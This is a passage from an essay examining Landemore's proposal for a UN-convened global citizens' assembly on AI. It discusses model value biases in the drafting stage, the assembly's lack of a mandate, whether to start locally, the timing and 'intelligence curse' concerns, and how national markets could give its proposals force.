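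The objection applies to the first stage of Landemore's plan, in which AI companies would pose the questions and their models would write the draft. Landemore concedes much of it, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any human society. Landemore proposes having several models debate, which would leave a record of positions raised and dropped, and having people deliberate and correct the draft later. The United Nations would convene the final assembly so that the companies would not own the process.

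Landemore also points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this instead of declaring them void. But the correction often took more than a century of campaigning, and in the meantime the people left out had to live under the rules. A company happy with the first draft would also have little reason to pay for the later stages.

Companies could answer much of this criticism fairly easily by letting an independent organiser choose the question, saying beforehand which decisions the result will affect, and giving a public reason for every recommendation they reject, as ministers in East Belgium must. They could still reject the advice, but outsiders could see when they did.

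### A mandate from nobody

There is no world electorate to authorise a global assembly, vote on its proposals or dismiss the politicians who follow them. The United Nations could convene such an assembly, but its members are states, and people in many of them cannot vote out their governments. The all-affected principle may give everyone a claim to be heard about AI, but it does not authorise 100 people chosen by lot to act for everyone.

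Landemore's main reply is that the alternative is worse, because a handful of companies and a couple of governments are already deciding for everyone else. This is a good reason to hold a global assembly and listen to it, but it doesn't show that people must obey it, since the companies' lack of a mandate doesn't give the assembly one. Landemore seems to accept this, as she claims only that the assembly would have the force of a declaration.

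Supporters of citizens' assemblies disagree about whether to start at the global level. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, expressed doubts about a global one on AI and argued for local and regional deliberation. A city council can act on advice about cameras in its streets, and residents can vote against councillors who ignore it. But no city can slow down a frontier laboratory in another country, so local assemblies do not address Landemore's main problem.

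An assembly could also be held too early. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post for people concerned about AI safety, gives the hypothetical example of a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s. People might have kept citing its conclusions long after the science had changed. The post also advises readers on when volunteering would make the most difference, and suggests that knowledgeable people coordinate. This advice is understandable from people who fear a catastrophe, but if enough of them followed it, the pool of volunteers would no longer resemble the public.

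Waiting also carries a risk. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* discusses a warning by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that once AI can replace workers, powerful people will have less reason to invest in the population, much as rulers with oil money can neglect theirs. If Drago and Laine are right, governments will find it easier to ignore an assembly in ten years than today. Holding an assembly early and having its conclusions expire after a few years would reduce the risk of outdated advice without delaying the assembly.

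A global assembly could get authority for its proposals one country at a time. A parliament could make the limits the assembly proposed a condition for selling AI systems in its market, and voters who disliked the law could replace the legislators who passed it. If the market were as large as the European Union, companies might change their models everywhere instead of making a separate version for it. People elsewhere would then live with the result without having voted for anyone involved, as they do now when a company in California changes its model.
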